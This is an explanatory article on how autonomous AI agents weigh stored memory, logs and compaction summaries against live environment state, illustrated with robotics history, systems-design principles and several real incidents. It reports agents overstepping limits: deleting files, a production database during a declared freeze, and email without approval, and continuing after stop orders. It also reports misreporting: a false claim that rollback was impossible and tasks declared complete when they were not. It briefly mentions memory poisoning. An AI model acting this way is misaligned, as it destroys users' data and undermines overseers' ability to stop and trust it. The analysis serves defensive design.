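# How far autonomous agents should trust their own memory, logs and environment state

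## Records, observations and the state of the world

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a command line, a browser or a company's payment system. The software around the model, called its harness, runs those tools, selects the text that the model receives at each step and stores whatever must last between steps. When a job takes hours or resumes every week for a year, much of the agent's information comes from records that it or someone else made earlier, such as notes, summaries and logs of past actions. These records can differ from the environment state, which is the actual current condition of the files, accounts, pages or machines. The agent can often check that state again, but checking takes time and money, and the result can also be misleading.

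The problem is much older than language models. Around 1990, roboticists argued over how much information about the world a machine should store in memory. By then, engineers of distributed systems (computers that work together over unreliable networks) had established practices for handling data that may be wrong.

### The agent loop and the places where records live

An agent works in a loop. It observes (reads a file, loads a page, receives the output of a command), decides what to do next, acts by calling a tool, and records what happened. For example, an agent that handles a small firm's bills might open an email containing invoice 17 from a supplier, work out that the bill is due, send a payment order to the bank, and add "invoice 17 paid" to its notes. A week later, the supplier sends a reminder. The agent can rely on its note and ignore the reminder, or it can check the bank account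 for the payment.

That line can be stored in several places. During the session it is in the context window, the text that the model can take in at one time, along with the log of tool calls and responses. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces the long history with a short summary, a step that developers call compaction. Compaction may reduce a page of output from the bank, with an order number, an execution date and the status "pending", to three words. To carry the line into later sessions, the harness can put it in a memory store, a collection of entries that it loads or searches when a new session starts, or the agent can write it to an ordinary file, such as a spreadsheet of bills. The line can also be saved in a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state at one moment. An agent that restarts from a checkpoint older than the payment has no note of it, even though the money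 has gone.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical case. According to its documentation, each session begins with a fresh context window. The agent carries knowledge between sessions through instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes itself, based on a user's corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation, but the model treats them as context and is not guaranteed to follow them. If two instructions conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic advises users to remove outdated entries periodically, and supplies an audit command that checks for problems such as references to files or commands that don't exist.

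Memory entries, logs and tool results all reach the model as text. Unless the harness labels them, a sentence from a month-old memory entry looks much like one that a bank's server returned two seconds ago.

### How records fail

A record is stale if it was true when written but the world has since changed. The firm's bank did pay invoice 17 on Monday, but on Thursday the supplier's bank returned the money because the account had closed. The note still reads "invoice 17 paid", and more care on Monday would not have prevented that. Researchers staged this kind of failure with Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s that planned its movements using an internal model of its surroundings. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) recalls experiments in which a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move, though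 it might notice the change later if it directly affected the current subtask.

Other records are wrong from the start. Perhaps the bank had only acknowledged receipt of the order and then rejected it, or the agent paid invoice 71 and wrote down 17. A date on the entry helps the reader judge how stale it may be, given how fast the environment changes, but it doesn't help identify an entry that was wrong when written. The agent has to catch such errors at the time of writing with a read-back, which means checking the account straight after the order and before adding the line to its notes.

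Finally, someone may have forged or planted the line. A clerk who has diverted the money can type "invoice 17 paid" into the shared notes so that nobody chases the bill. An outsider can get the same result without editing the notes directly, by hiding text in a document that the agent reads and then stores. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a forger chooses which entry to falsify and can add a believable date and order number. So even if an agent's notes have usually been accurate, that is weak evidence for an entry that somebody had a reason to fake.

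### How observations fail

Suppose the agent opens the account seconds after sending the order and finds no payment. The page may show a copy of the ledger that the bank refreshes every few minutes. Engineers call a service eventually consistent if its reads may lag behind its writes for a while. *Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes an early example, the Grapevine mail system, which kept copies of its names and distribution lists on machines across the United States. Updates spread between sites by mail, and until an update had reached every site, two sites could have different records of whether a person was on a list. This hardly mattered for Grapevine, but with the invoice, an agent that always trusts the latest reading over its own note will pay twice, because the note is right and the page is out of date.

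An agent can also misread an up-to-date page. The account may show a payment for another supplier's invoice 17, or list the right payment as "scheduled", and the agent may take either as proof that the invoice was paid. Robots had a simpler version of this problem. According to Brooks, the Stanford Cart failed outdoors because shadows moved with the sun and disrupted its estimate of its own position.

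The remaining possibility is that an attacker controls what the agent sees. The page may be a copy of the bank's site on somebody else's server, or a program on the agent's machine may rewrite the list of transactions before it appears. Waiting a few minutes fixes a lag, and rereading the details often fixes a misreading, but neither helps here because the agent will see the same false information each time. The agent needs to check the facts through a channel the attacker does not control, such as by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract.

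### The world as its own best model

In 1991 Brooks criticized robots that relied too much on their records. Shakey, the Cart and a French robot called Hilare sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a path inside the model and then followed it. While planning, they could ignore the actual world. The method was extremely slow, even in surroundings that the builders had arranged to suit the robots and kept mostly still. Brooks's own robots consulted their sensors continuously and kept no central model. The slogan was "The world is its own best model". *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that the world is never out of date and leaves out no detail, so "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough".

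Herbert, a robot that took empty soda cans from office desks, is an extreme example of this approach. The part of Herbert that found cans steered the robot until its arm was in front of one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started to reach when the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. No component stored an expectation about what would happen next, so a change could not contradict one, and a person could hand Herbert a can. Brooks reports that Allen, the first robot of this type, outperformed the Cart at comparable tasks with far less computation, though the two had different sensors.

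A bill-paying agent on Herbert's plan would keep no notes and would read the bank's ledger every time the question came up. That works if checking takes little effort, if the reading is accurate and recent, and if the present state of the world contains everything the decision depends on. Software agents meet the first condition more easily than robots do. *Intelligence without Robots*, a published reply to Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* and *Intelligence without Representation*, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, partly because experiments there cost relatively little. The last condition causes trouble because the ledger shows whether money left the account, but not that the manager asked on Tuesday to hold the payment until a dispute was over. Brooks did not deny that a robot may need some memory, and his group's robot Toto mapped the landmarks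 it passed and used the map to find its way back.

### Belief states

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot that cannot get by on its latest observation. It moves through an office building where many corridors look alike, its wheels sometimes slip, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A robot that mapped each observation straight to an action would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. The authors give it a belief state instead: a probability for every state the world could be in. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the robot computes the new probability of each state *s′* from the old ones:

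b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

*T* is the probability that the action leads from state *s* to state *s′*, *O* is the probability of seeing *o* on arriving in *s′*, and the divisor makes the results add up to one. The paper's small example has four squares in a row. The robot recognises the third square, the goal, on sight, but the others look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. The robot starts with equal probabilities of one third on squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is on the last square, even though it observed the same thing after both moves.

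A belief state computed this way is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the agent's decisions. The agent can therefore throw the log away. This is a strong result in favour of records, but it assumes that the agent's model of the world, *T* and *O*, is complete and correct.

The invoice shows how a wrong model can mislead an agent even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent has just sent the order and puts the probability that the invoice is paid at 0.9. It opens the account and sees no payment. If a genuine payment is missing from the page one time in five during the first minute, and an unpaid invoice never shows up as paid, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or about 0.64. The invoice is still more likely to be paid than not, so the agent should wait. If the agent's model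 leaves out the lag and allows only a one per cent chance that a genuine payment is missing, the same observation lowers the probability to 0.08, and the agent pays again.

The theory can represent staleness through *T*, which can include the chance that a payment bounces, and lag and misreading through *O*. It can represent an attacker only if the designer thought to model one. The theory also assumes that the belief state passes intact from one step to the next, which nobody can promise of a text file of notes. Kaelbling and colleagues note that their agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that, with a correct model, the beliefs match the true probabilities and the reward is therefore real. Without a correct model, that answer fails, and an agent can score its own work as a success just because its notes are favorable.

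### Lampson's hints

Systems engineers rarely have a correct model of everything that can go wrong, and their methods don't require one. Lampson, who built computers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, defined a hint as the saved result of a computation that may be wrong, so there must be a way to check it before taking any action that can't be undone. The check compares the hint with what Lampson called the truth, which is information kept correct with great care, even if it is slow to search. Hints are meant to save time, so they should also be right nearly always. *Hints versus caches* (Saltzer, 1996), a teaching note for a systems course, contrasts a hint with a cache, another kind of stored answer, which has to be authoritative and is therefore generally harder to build.

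Lampson's main example is the file system of the Alto, an early personal computer. Each page on the disk carried a label with the identifier of its file and the page's number within that file. The labels were the authoritative record, but finding a file from them alone meant searching the whole disk, so the Alto also kept directories that listed where each file began. The system went to the address in the directory, compared the label there with what it expected, and only then read or wrote. This check did not slow the transfer. If a directory turned out to be wrong, the system could rebuild it by scanning the labels.

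The note "invoice 17 paid" is a good hint if the agent can check the bank's ledger before doing anything irreversible, such as sending the money again. The agent can rely on the note alone when drafting the weekly summary, because an error there is easy to correct later. If no check is available, or the check is as doubtful as the note, then the note is not a hint by Lampson's definition, no matter how often it has been right.

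Lampson also describes systems in which the log is the truth and the current state of an object is "very much like a hint". The system logs every update and can rebuild the object by rerunning the entries. This works only if every change to the object goes through the log. An agent's log of its own actions seldom meets that condition, because the supplier, the bank and the firm's other staff act on the same accounts without writing to the log.

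The word has since appeared in the design of agents. In March 2026 part of the source code of Claude Code leaked, which Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026). According to VentureBeat, the code instructs the agent to treat its memory as a "hint" and to verify facts against the codebase before it proceeds. The agent must also wait until a file write succeeds before updating its memory index, which guards against notes that are wrong from the start. The developer blog AkitaOnRails (2026) adds that the memory leaves out whatever the agent can work out from the code, such as the file structure. The memory therefore holds no copies of these facts that could go stale.

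### The end-to-end argument

A hint must be checked against something, and it is easy to choose the wrong thing. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a file transfer from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data, the software may make a copying mistake, the network may drop or alter a packet, and either machine may crash partway through. The paper recommends a final check instead of strengthening every step. B reads the finished copy back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match. A more reliable network reduces the number of retries but cannot replace the final check, because the file can also be damaged outside the network.

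"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that join one local network to another. Programmers wrongly took this to mean that transmission was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

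The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed to the sender that each message had reached the target machine, but this was of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the machine had acted on the message, which only the application at the far end could provide. When the bank's server answers the agent's payment order with "request accepted", it has confirmed only that the order arrived. An agent that writes "invoice 17 paid" on that basis has made the same mistake as the MIT programmers.

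Saltzer and colleagues call the end-to-end argument a guideline and warn that identifying the ends takes care. If the manager asked the agent to submit a payment order, the end is the bank's record of the order. If the job was to settle the debt, the end is the supplier's account, which the agent probably cannot open. A failed check is also harder to handle here than in a file transfer, where the program can just start again. A second payment order may pay the supplier twice unless the bank accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that makes it carry out a given request at most once. Lampson observed that the strategy also requires a quick, easy test for success. A checksum is enough for a file, but confirming payment of invoice 17 may mean emailing the supplier and waiting a day for the reply.

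## Files and a database lost because agents did not check the system

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent that runs text commands on a computer. Gupta is a product lead at the security firm Cyware and does not consider himself a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He asked the agent to rename a folder of small programming experiments and move its contents into a new folder. A few commands later the files were gone. The agent had a false record of what one of its own commands had done, and it acted on that record without checking the disk. No attacker was involved, and nobody else was changing the folder.

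### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells the episode from Gupta's post-mortem. The agent correctly noticed that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. It then ran `mkdir` to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

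The agent's next command was `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk covers every file in the current folder but not its subfolders, which the agent tried to move separately. The two dots mean that the target is beside the current folder. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on how agents recover from mistakes, the agent also listed the contents of the original folder, saw no files there, and declared this stage complete.

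The agent did check the environment, but it looked in the original folder, which would be empty whether the files had been moved safely or destroyed on the way. Only checking the new folder would have shown which had happened. Gupta looked for the new folder, could not find it, and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched for the files in that folder, which had never existed, and finally wrote that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically".

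### How a move can destroy files

Gupta's explanation depends on how the Windows `move` command treats its target. If the target is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. Otherwise, the command renames the file, according to tldr's *move*, a short reference page. Suppose a folder holds `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and there is no folder called `project` one level up. Moving `a.txt` to `..\project` then produces a file called `project` with the contents of `a.txt`. Moving `b.txt` to the same path replaces that file, and moving `c.txt` replaces it again. The only file left is `project`, with the contents of `c.txt`.

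In this account, every move can report success because each one completes a valid rename. Linux has the same problem with single files. In a Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, mirrored on frontpage, one commenter moved a file to a nonexistent target and got back a zero, the code for success. On Windows, according to a commenter in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, a backslash at the end of the target marks it as a folder, so the command stops with an error if that folder doesn't exist.

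Most retellings overstate how certain it is that Gupta's files were lost this way. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and had produced the analysis with the help of AI. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` asks for confirmation by default before it overwrites a file. But one commenter pointed out that it skips this step when it runs from a batch file, which is a stored list of commands, and Gemini CLI may have worked that way.

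The asterisk is a bigger problem. According to Windows' built-in help, reproduced on CodeProject, the user can give a new filename only when moving a single file. The commenter who raised the point about batch files also wrote that moving several files to one filename aborts with an error. Another said that Windows would have created the missing folder. There is also some doubt about which `move` the agent ran. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes the transcript as a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell, a newer Windows command line, `move` is shorthand for a different program that by default will not overwrite an existing file.

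If the files had overwritten one another, the last one should have remained. WinBuzzer reports that one file did, but a commenter who went through the transcript found no remaining file in the command output and called its absence the "smoking gun" against Gupta's explanation. Several other commenters guessed that the harness had blocked or altered commands that reached outside the project folder. That would explain the failed `mkdir`, but it doesn't obviously explain the lost files.

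The agent's explanation doesn't establish what happened to the files. It wrote that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". A commenter in *Another AI fail*, a discussion on another forum, objected that moving files to a missing folder should produce an error, not delete them. The agent wrote its explanation after the loss, from the same transcript that had misled it and with no other information about the disk, so its account deserves about as much weight as a reader's guess from the same text. The remaining evidence is Gupta's report that the files disappeared, and the fact that neither he nor the agent could find the folder they were meant to be in.

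### Reading back after a local command

The agent could have prevented the loss by listing the new folder after running `mkdir` and before moving any files. Windows would have returned an error saying it could not find the folder, and every file would still have been in its original place. This is true whichever explanation of the loss is right, because all of them start from a missing folder. If the harness had blocked the listing too, the agent would have had no confirmation that the folder existed, which is also a reason to stop. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta identified the lack of this "read-after-write" check as the central fault.

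A simpler safeguard is to check the exit status, a number that each command returns when it finishes. Zero means success and any other number means some kind of failure. If `mkdir` returned an error, a harness that passed the number to the model or refused to continue would have caught the problem without a further command. But one participant in the Hacker News thread, who uses several coding agents, had seen tools that did not tell the model whether a terminal command had failed, and others that cut the output so short that it was useless. The software around the model may therefore be partly to blame for a false record.

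An exit status is still only an acknowledgement, like the ARPANET's confirmation that a message had reached the target machine. In the Linux test, the command returned zero after turning a file into something the user had not asked for. A read-back has to check for the result the user wanted, which in Gupta's case was a folder containing a particular set of files. For files that matter, it is safer to copy them, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals, because a failed copy then wastes only some time and disk space.

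Read-backs are also easiest with local files. Once a command on an ordinary disk has finished, the next listing normally shows its effect, without the lag of an eventually consistent service. Some remote actions leave no trace that the agent can read back. Listing a local folder takes a fraction of a second, and Gupta's agent had already run one listing, but of the wrong folder.

### What a Terraform state file records

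Alexey Grigorev lost a production database in early 2026, and a different kind of record was at fault. His agent, Claude Code, was using Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, networks and databases at a cloud provider. An engineer writes configuration files that describe what should exist, and Terraform sends the provider the requests needed to make the setup match them.

To do this, Terraform needs a record of which objects at the provider correspond to which lines of the configuration, and it keeps that record in a state file. If the configuration describes a database for a course website, the state file holds Amazon's identifier for the actual database and the database's settings when Terraform last read them. Unless the engineer arranges otherwise, the state file is an ordinary file in the project folder on the engineer's own computer.

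`terraform plan` shows the changes that would make the live system match the configuration, and `terraform apply` makes those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes every object listed in the state file. If the state file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the configuration as not yet built and plans to create all of it.

### How Grigorev lost his database

Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community of more than 100,000 learners according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him. He teaches Terraform, and told Rootly that he knew this project so well that running `terraform apply` felt natural. He was setting up a second website, AI Shipping Labs. According to dbaplus Community's *How a Single AI‑Driven Command Wiped 2.5 Years of Production Data*, the plan was to move it from GitHub's free hosting to Amazon's cloud using the existing Terraform configuration.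 To save money, Grigorev wanted the new site to share the course platform's private network and gateway machine, which he later called his first mistake. Sharing them meant that one set of Terraform files covered both an experiment and a live service.

The sequence of events comes from Grigorev's own account. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Instead of going through the plan by hand, he writes, "I let Claude Code run terraform plan and then terraform apply" (quoted in a Hacker News thread, *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, dsr12, 2026). Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the course platform, so it began to build a second copy. Grigorev noticed the unexpectedly long list of new objects and interrupted the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

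He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform files from the old laptop, including the older state file, which listed the real course platform. The agent replaced the current state file with the older one. It then switched from removing duplicates individually to running `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created these objects and was the tidiest way to remove them. Terraform deleted what the state file listed. According to Fortune (2026), the automation erased the production system when it should have cleaned up duplicates.

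Grigorev announced on X that he had lost two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, in a post reproduced in deepakness's *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. The automated snapshots he had counted on as backups were gone too. Amazon's database service normally removes a database's automated backups when it deletes the database, so a single command could delete both. Grigorev contacted Amazon's business support, which restored the data within about a day from a copy he could not access himself. The ten per cent in the thread's title is due to the higher level of support.

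The first commenter in that thread argued that the whole purpose of Terraform's two-step process is to confirm that the plan looks right before applying it. The plan wrongly listed a website that was already serving students among the things to build. Noticing the error required knowing from outside Terraform that the course platform existed, which anyone could have checked by opening the site in a browser.

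### Refresh, drift and the wrong system

Terraform treats each entry in its state file as a hint in Lampson's sense. Before making a plan, it normally performs a refresh, which queries the cloud provider for the current settings of every object in the file. Engineers call a difference between the recorded and actual settings "drift". If a colleague has enlarged the database through Amazon's website, for example, the state file still shows the old size, and the refresh reveals the change. The plan command also has a mode that reports drift without proposing changes to any live object.

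The refresh protects against stale entries, but it looks up only the resources listed in the state file. It could not have protected Grigorev, because the file was missing. With nothing to look up, Terraform found no drift, even though a complete production system was running in the same Amazon account.

With the older file in place, however, each entry referred to a real database, server or network. Even a perfect match between the file and Amazon's records would not have shown whether those objects were safe to delete. The agent had been asked to remove duplicates, but the file listed the originals. In the bill-paying example from the previous section, this would be like opening a different company's bank page. Even if the page were genuine and up to the minute, it would be a mistake to pay or cancel invoices based on it.

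Terraform has a partial defence against mixing up state files. Each file carries an identifier for the history it belongs to and a number that rises with each change. When an engineer uploads a state file with Terraform's own command, Terraform rejects it by default if the identifiers differ or the existing file has a higher number. Copying a file into the project folder bypasses this check. Matching identifiers also show only that two files share a history, not that the history belongs to the production system.

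An agent could have caught the error by checking whether the objects it was about to delete were the duplicates. The duplicates were new and could hardly have contained students' work, while the real database held years of it. Asking Amazon for each object's creation date, or counting the rows in the database, would have shown that the list was wrong. Terraform can print the objects it is about to destroy, so the list was available to check.

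In a similar but smaller incident, a user in the Hacker News thread on Gemini CLI reported that Claude had once tried to reset a code repository to an earlier version without first verifying that this would erase only its own changes. The agent needed to know who had made the changes, and checking that they existed would not have helped there either.

An agent can get this judgement wrong, so it helps to have safeguards that don't depend on it. Amazon's databases have a deletion-protection setting. While it is on, Amazon refuses any request to delete the database, whatever the state file lists. This setting and backups that Terraform does not manage both limit the damage when someone acts on the wrong record, though neither makes the record more accurate.

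### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

Grigorev's data had seemed lost but was recoverable. The same thing had happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who was building a prototype with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a freeze on changes. According to Slashdot's summary of press reports, the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

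The agent's statement was about the environment state, and Lemkin could test it by trying the rollback function. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost recoverable data because of a false report. Vanlightly concludes from this case and Gupta's that an agent that caused damage because it misunderstood the system is a poor choice to repair it. He would not have wanted Gemini CLI to attempt a repair. He recommends preparing the means of recovery outside the agent, such as read-only backups, versioned data, and a journal that records each operation before it runs. A person can then reconstruct what happened without relying on the agent's memory.

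### Measuring whether agents look first

These incidents became known because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how common the underlying fault is. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests for it systematically, with 362 tasks built from 17 scenarios. Each task starts in the middle of somebody's work, with some items finished, some missing and some wrong, whereas most tests of agents, according to the paper, start from a clean environment. The agent types one command at a time, up to 25 per task, to operate a simulated office with a task board, a calendar, email, files and a few other services.

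In one typical task, the user asks the agent to deal with an email thread about a budget, add whatever is missing to the task board and calendar, write a handover note and send a colleague an update. The board already contains the follow-up task. The reference solution has seven commands. The first five only read the email (two commands), the board (one) and the calendar (two), and the last two write the note and send the update. An agent that starts by creating a follow-up task fails, even if its note is good.

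Scoring depends only on the state that the agent leaves behind, not on the steps it took. Under the strict measure, an agent passes a task only if every required check passes. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 45.3 per cent of the tasks, and the weakest, Kimi-K2.5, passed 35.9 per cent. The overall scores are close, but pass rates vary very widely between scenarios. The table gives the strict pass rates, in per cent, for all tasks and for two of the scenarios.

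| Model | All tasks | Resuming interrupted work | Replacing a wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 90 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3 | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9 | 43 | 13 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6 | 33 | 17 |
| o3 | 39.5 | 47 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7 | 33 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9 | 17 | 0 |

In the resuming scenario, the next step is already on the board and a meeting is already in the calendar. Only a handover file and an email are missing. Lai and colleagues attribute the spread across models, from 17 to 90 per cent, to whether a model inspects the existing state before it acts. Models that skip this check tend to create the task and the meeting again, and the benchmark rejects duplicates. In the paper's example, the user explicitly tells the agent to check the board and the calendar and to leave the existing setup alone, so the weaker models did not fail because they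 lacked instructions.

A user in the Gemini CLI thread described much the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Claude was working through a to-do list and redid an item that was already ticked off. It found files in the relevant directory, deleted them and wrote new ones, even though both the list and the files showed that the work was done.

Lai and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they infer it from how the runs failed. They do not report how often each model inspected the state, or whether runs that began with an inspection succeeded more often. The number of commands each model used loosely supports the explanation. On tasks whose reference solution takes six commands, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 6.6. On the nine-command tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 8.1, fewer than the reference solution, which leaves little room for inspection. However, the counts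 for the Claude models come from partly overlapping sets of runs, and an extra command could as easily be a repeated search as a useful check.

The results in the last column of the table are harder to explain just by whether agents checked the board. In these tasks, an item on the board is wrong, and the agent must retire it, create the correct version and add a matching meeting. No model got above roughly 17 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex came first, while the two Claude models, which were by far the best at resuming interrupted work, almost never succeeded. If the Claude models did well at resuming work because they looked at the board, they presumably looked at it here too. They may be more inclined to leave existing items alone, which is right when resuming work but wrong when an item needs replacing, though the paper does not test this.

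According to Lai and colleagues, the usual failure in the replacement tasks is doing only half the job. The model retires the wrong item and stops, or creates the correct one and leaves the wrong one beside it. They call this hallucinated completion, because the model acts as though it had finished. It shows up in the partial-credit score, which measures how much of each task a model got right. GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest partial score, 0.82 out of 1, but ranks only fourth on the strict measure. Checking the board after the last command would reveal the leftover or missing item, just as listing the new folder would have shown Gupta's agent that it did not exist. Checking at the start cannot catch this error, because the agent makes it later.

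Agents did much better when they had less to decide. When the setup was already complete and the agent only had to confirm it and send a summary, every model scored at least 90 per cent. Even Kimi-K2.5, which scored only 17 per cent on interrupted work, scored 100 per cent. But no model scored above 17 per cent when the agent had to inspect the configuration, the board and the calendar before closing a release. Agents seem to find it easier to read the state than to decide which parts of it to keep and which to remove. Grigorev's agent also went wrong in making that decision.

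Lai and colleagues ran the benchmark on one fixed set of tasks and give no confidence intervals, so the order of models a point or two apart means little, but the gap between 17 and 90 per cent is too wide to dismiss for that reason. They also found that running more commands often did not improve results, because models repeated searches or made further changes that did not help.

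## An agent's own summaries: the emptied inbox and the game notes

Gupta's and Grigorev's agents could have found their mistakes by checking a folder or a list of databases. Mistakes in an agent's summary of its own work are harder to catch, because the summary replaces the text that would reveal them. In February 2026 an agent deleted email although its user had asked only for suggestions. She said the software had dropped her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed the session.

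### How compaction works

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time: the standing instructions, the tool definitions, and every message and tool result so far. Eventually the conversation no longer fits in the context window, and the request fails. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains how one coding agent, Pi, handles this limit.

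Pi checks the length of the conversation after each turn and starts compaction when the length nears the limit. It can also compact mid-turn if a request has failed for being too long. Other harnesses use a fixed threshold. The default in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, is 90 per cent of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

Pi keeps the most recent messages word for word, about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or roughly 5 to 20 turns. It sends everything older to a model in a separate request for a structured summary, with sections for the goal, the progress and the key decisions. This request leaves out the usual instructions about being a coding assistant. The summariser may be a different model from the one doing the work. When the work resumes, the working model receives the standing instructions, the tools, the summary, the recent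 messages and whatever the user types next.

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version in which the service drops every message before the summary. Pi stores its summary as plain text. OpenAI encrypts the condensed item and describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable", so users can't read it to check whether an instruction is still there.

The model that continues the work can't detect what is missing either. Suppose the manager tells the bill-paying agent to hold invoice 17 until a dispute is over, and the harness compacts the session two hundred emails later. The summary records that the goal is to clear the outstanding bills, that eleven are paid, and that invoice 17 is unpaid. All of this is true, but nothing shows that the manager's instruction was left out. The agent might have caught a false statement by comparing it with the bank's ledger, but this summary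 matches the ledger, so the agent pays the invoice.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. On 23 February 2026 she described on X what it had done, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied her posts to his weblog. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

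Her screenshot covers the next few minutes. The agent was running commands, and in a comment on one of them it wrote that it would "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

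Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. Goldman's Fortune report, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), says it deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. The command in the screenshot spared recent mail and the keep list, so "entire" is probably too strong.

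Yue made this diagnosis herself. Her screenshot does not include the summary, and she admitted she had not worked everything out. Before the incident, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages Yue sent while it was deleting. Perhaps OpenClaw did not pass them to the model until the run of commands had finished. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that the software has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of the messages in her screenshot was just that word.

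A controlled version of the case makes her diagnosis more plausible. In the main example in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, with the condition "Don't act until I tell you to", and the agent at first complies. Compaction then drops the condition and changes the task to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. The paper points out that the work seems to carry on normally, which hides the loss of the condition.

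Documentation for OpenClaw (2026) from shortly before the incident describes a partial safeguard, a silent step just before compaction in which the agent can save notes to its memory files. Whether that step ran on Yue's machine is unknown, and it preserves an instruction only if the model identifies it as worth saving. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a later version of the same documentation, users get no notice of compaction unless they turn one on, so Yue probably had no cue to repeat her instruction.

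### Lost facts and lost instructions

If a summary leaves out a folder's location, the agent can find the folder again by listing the disk. But Yue's instruction existed only in the conversation, so the agent could not have recovered it by rereading every email in the inbox.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured both kinds of loss with recent models. Forcing models with million-token windows to compact at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens barely changed their scores on long tasks. But of three rules that applied to a task, about one was missing from the summary after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

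These results are compatible because a coding agent can reread most of the task's state from files. A test that scores only the finished program won't detect a lost rule unless breaking the rule also breaks the program. Yue's trial couldn't reveal a lost rule either, because her test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. Weeks of good behaviour there were therefore little evidence of how the agent would behave in her real inbox.

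*Lost in Context Compaction* reports heavier losses. In the best result on a set of constraints that people had typed during real coding work, 28.6 per cent survived. The two studies used different material, and a summariser probably overlooks a constraint mentioned in passing more easily than one presented as a rule.

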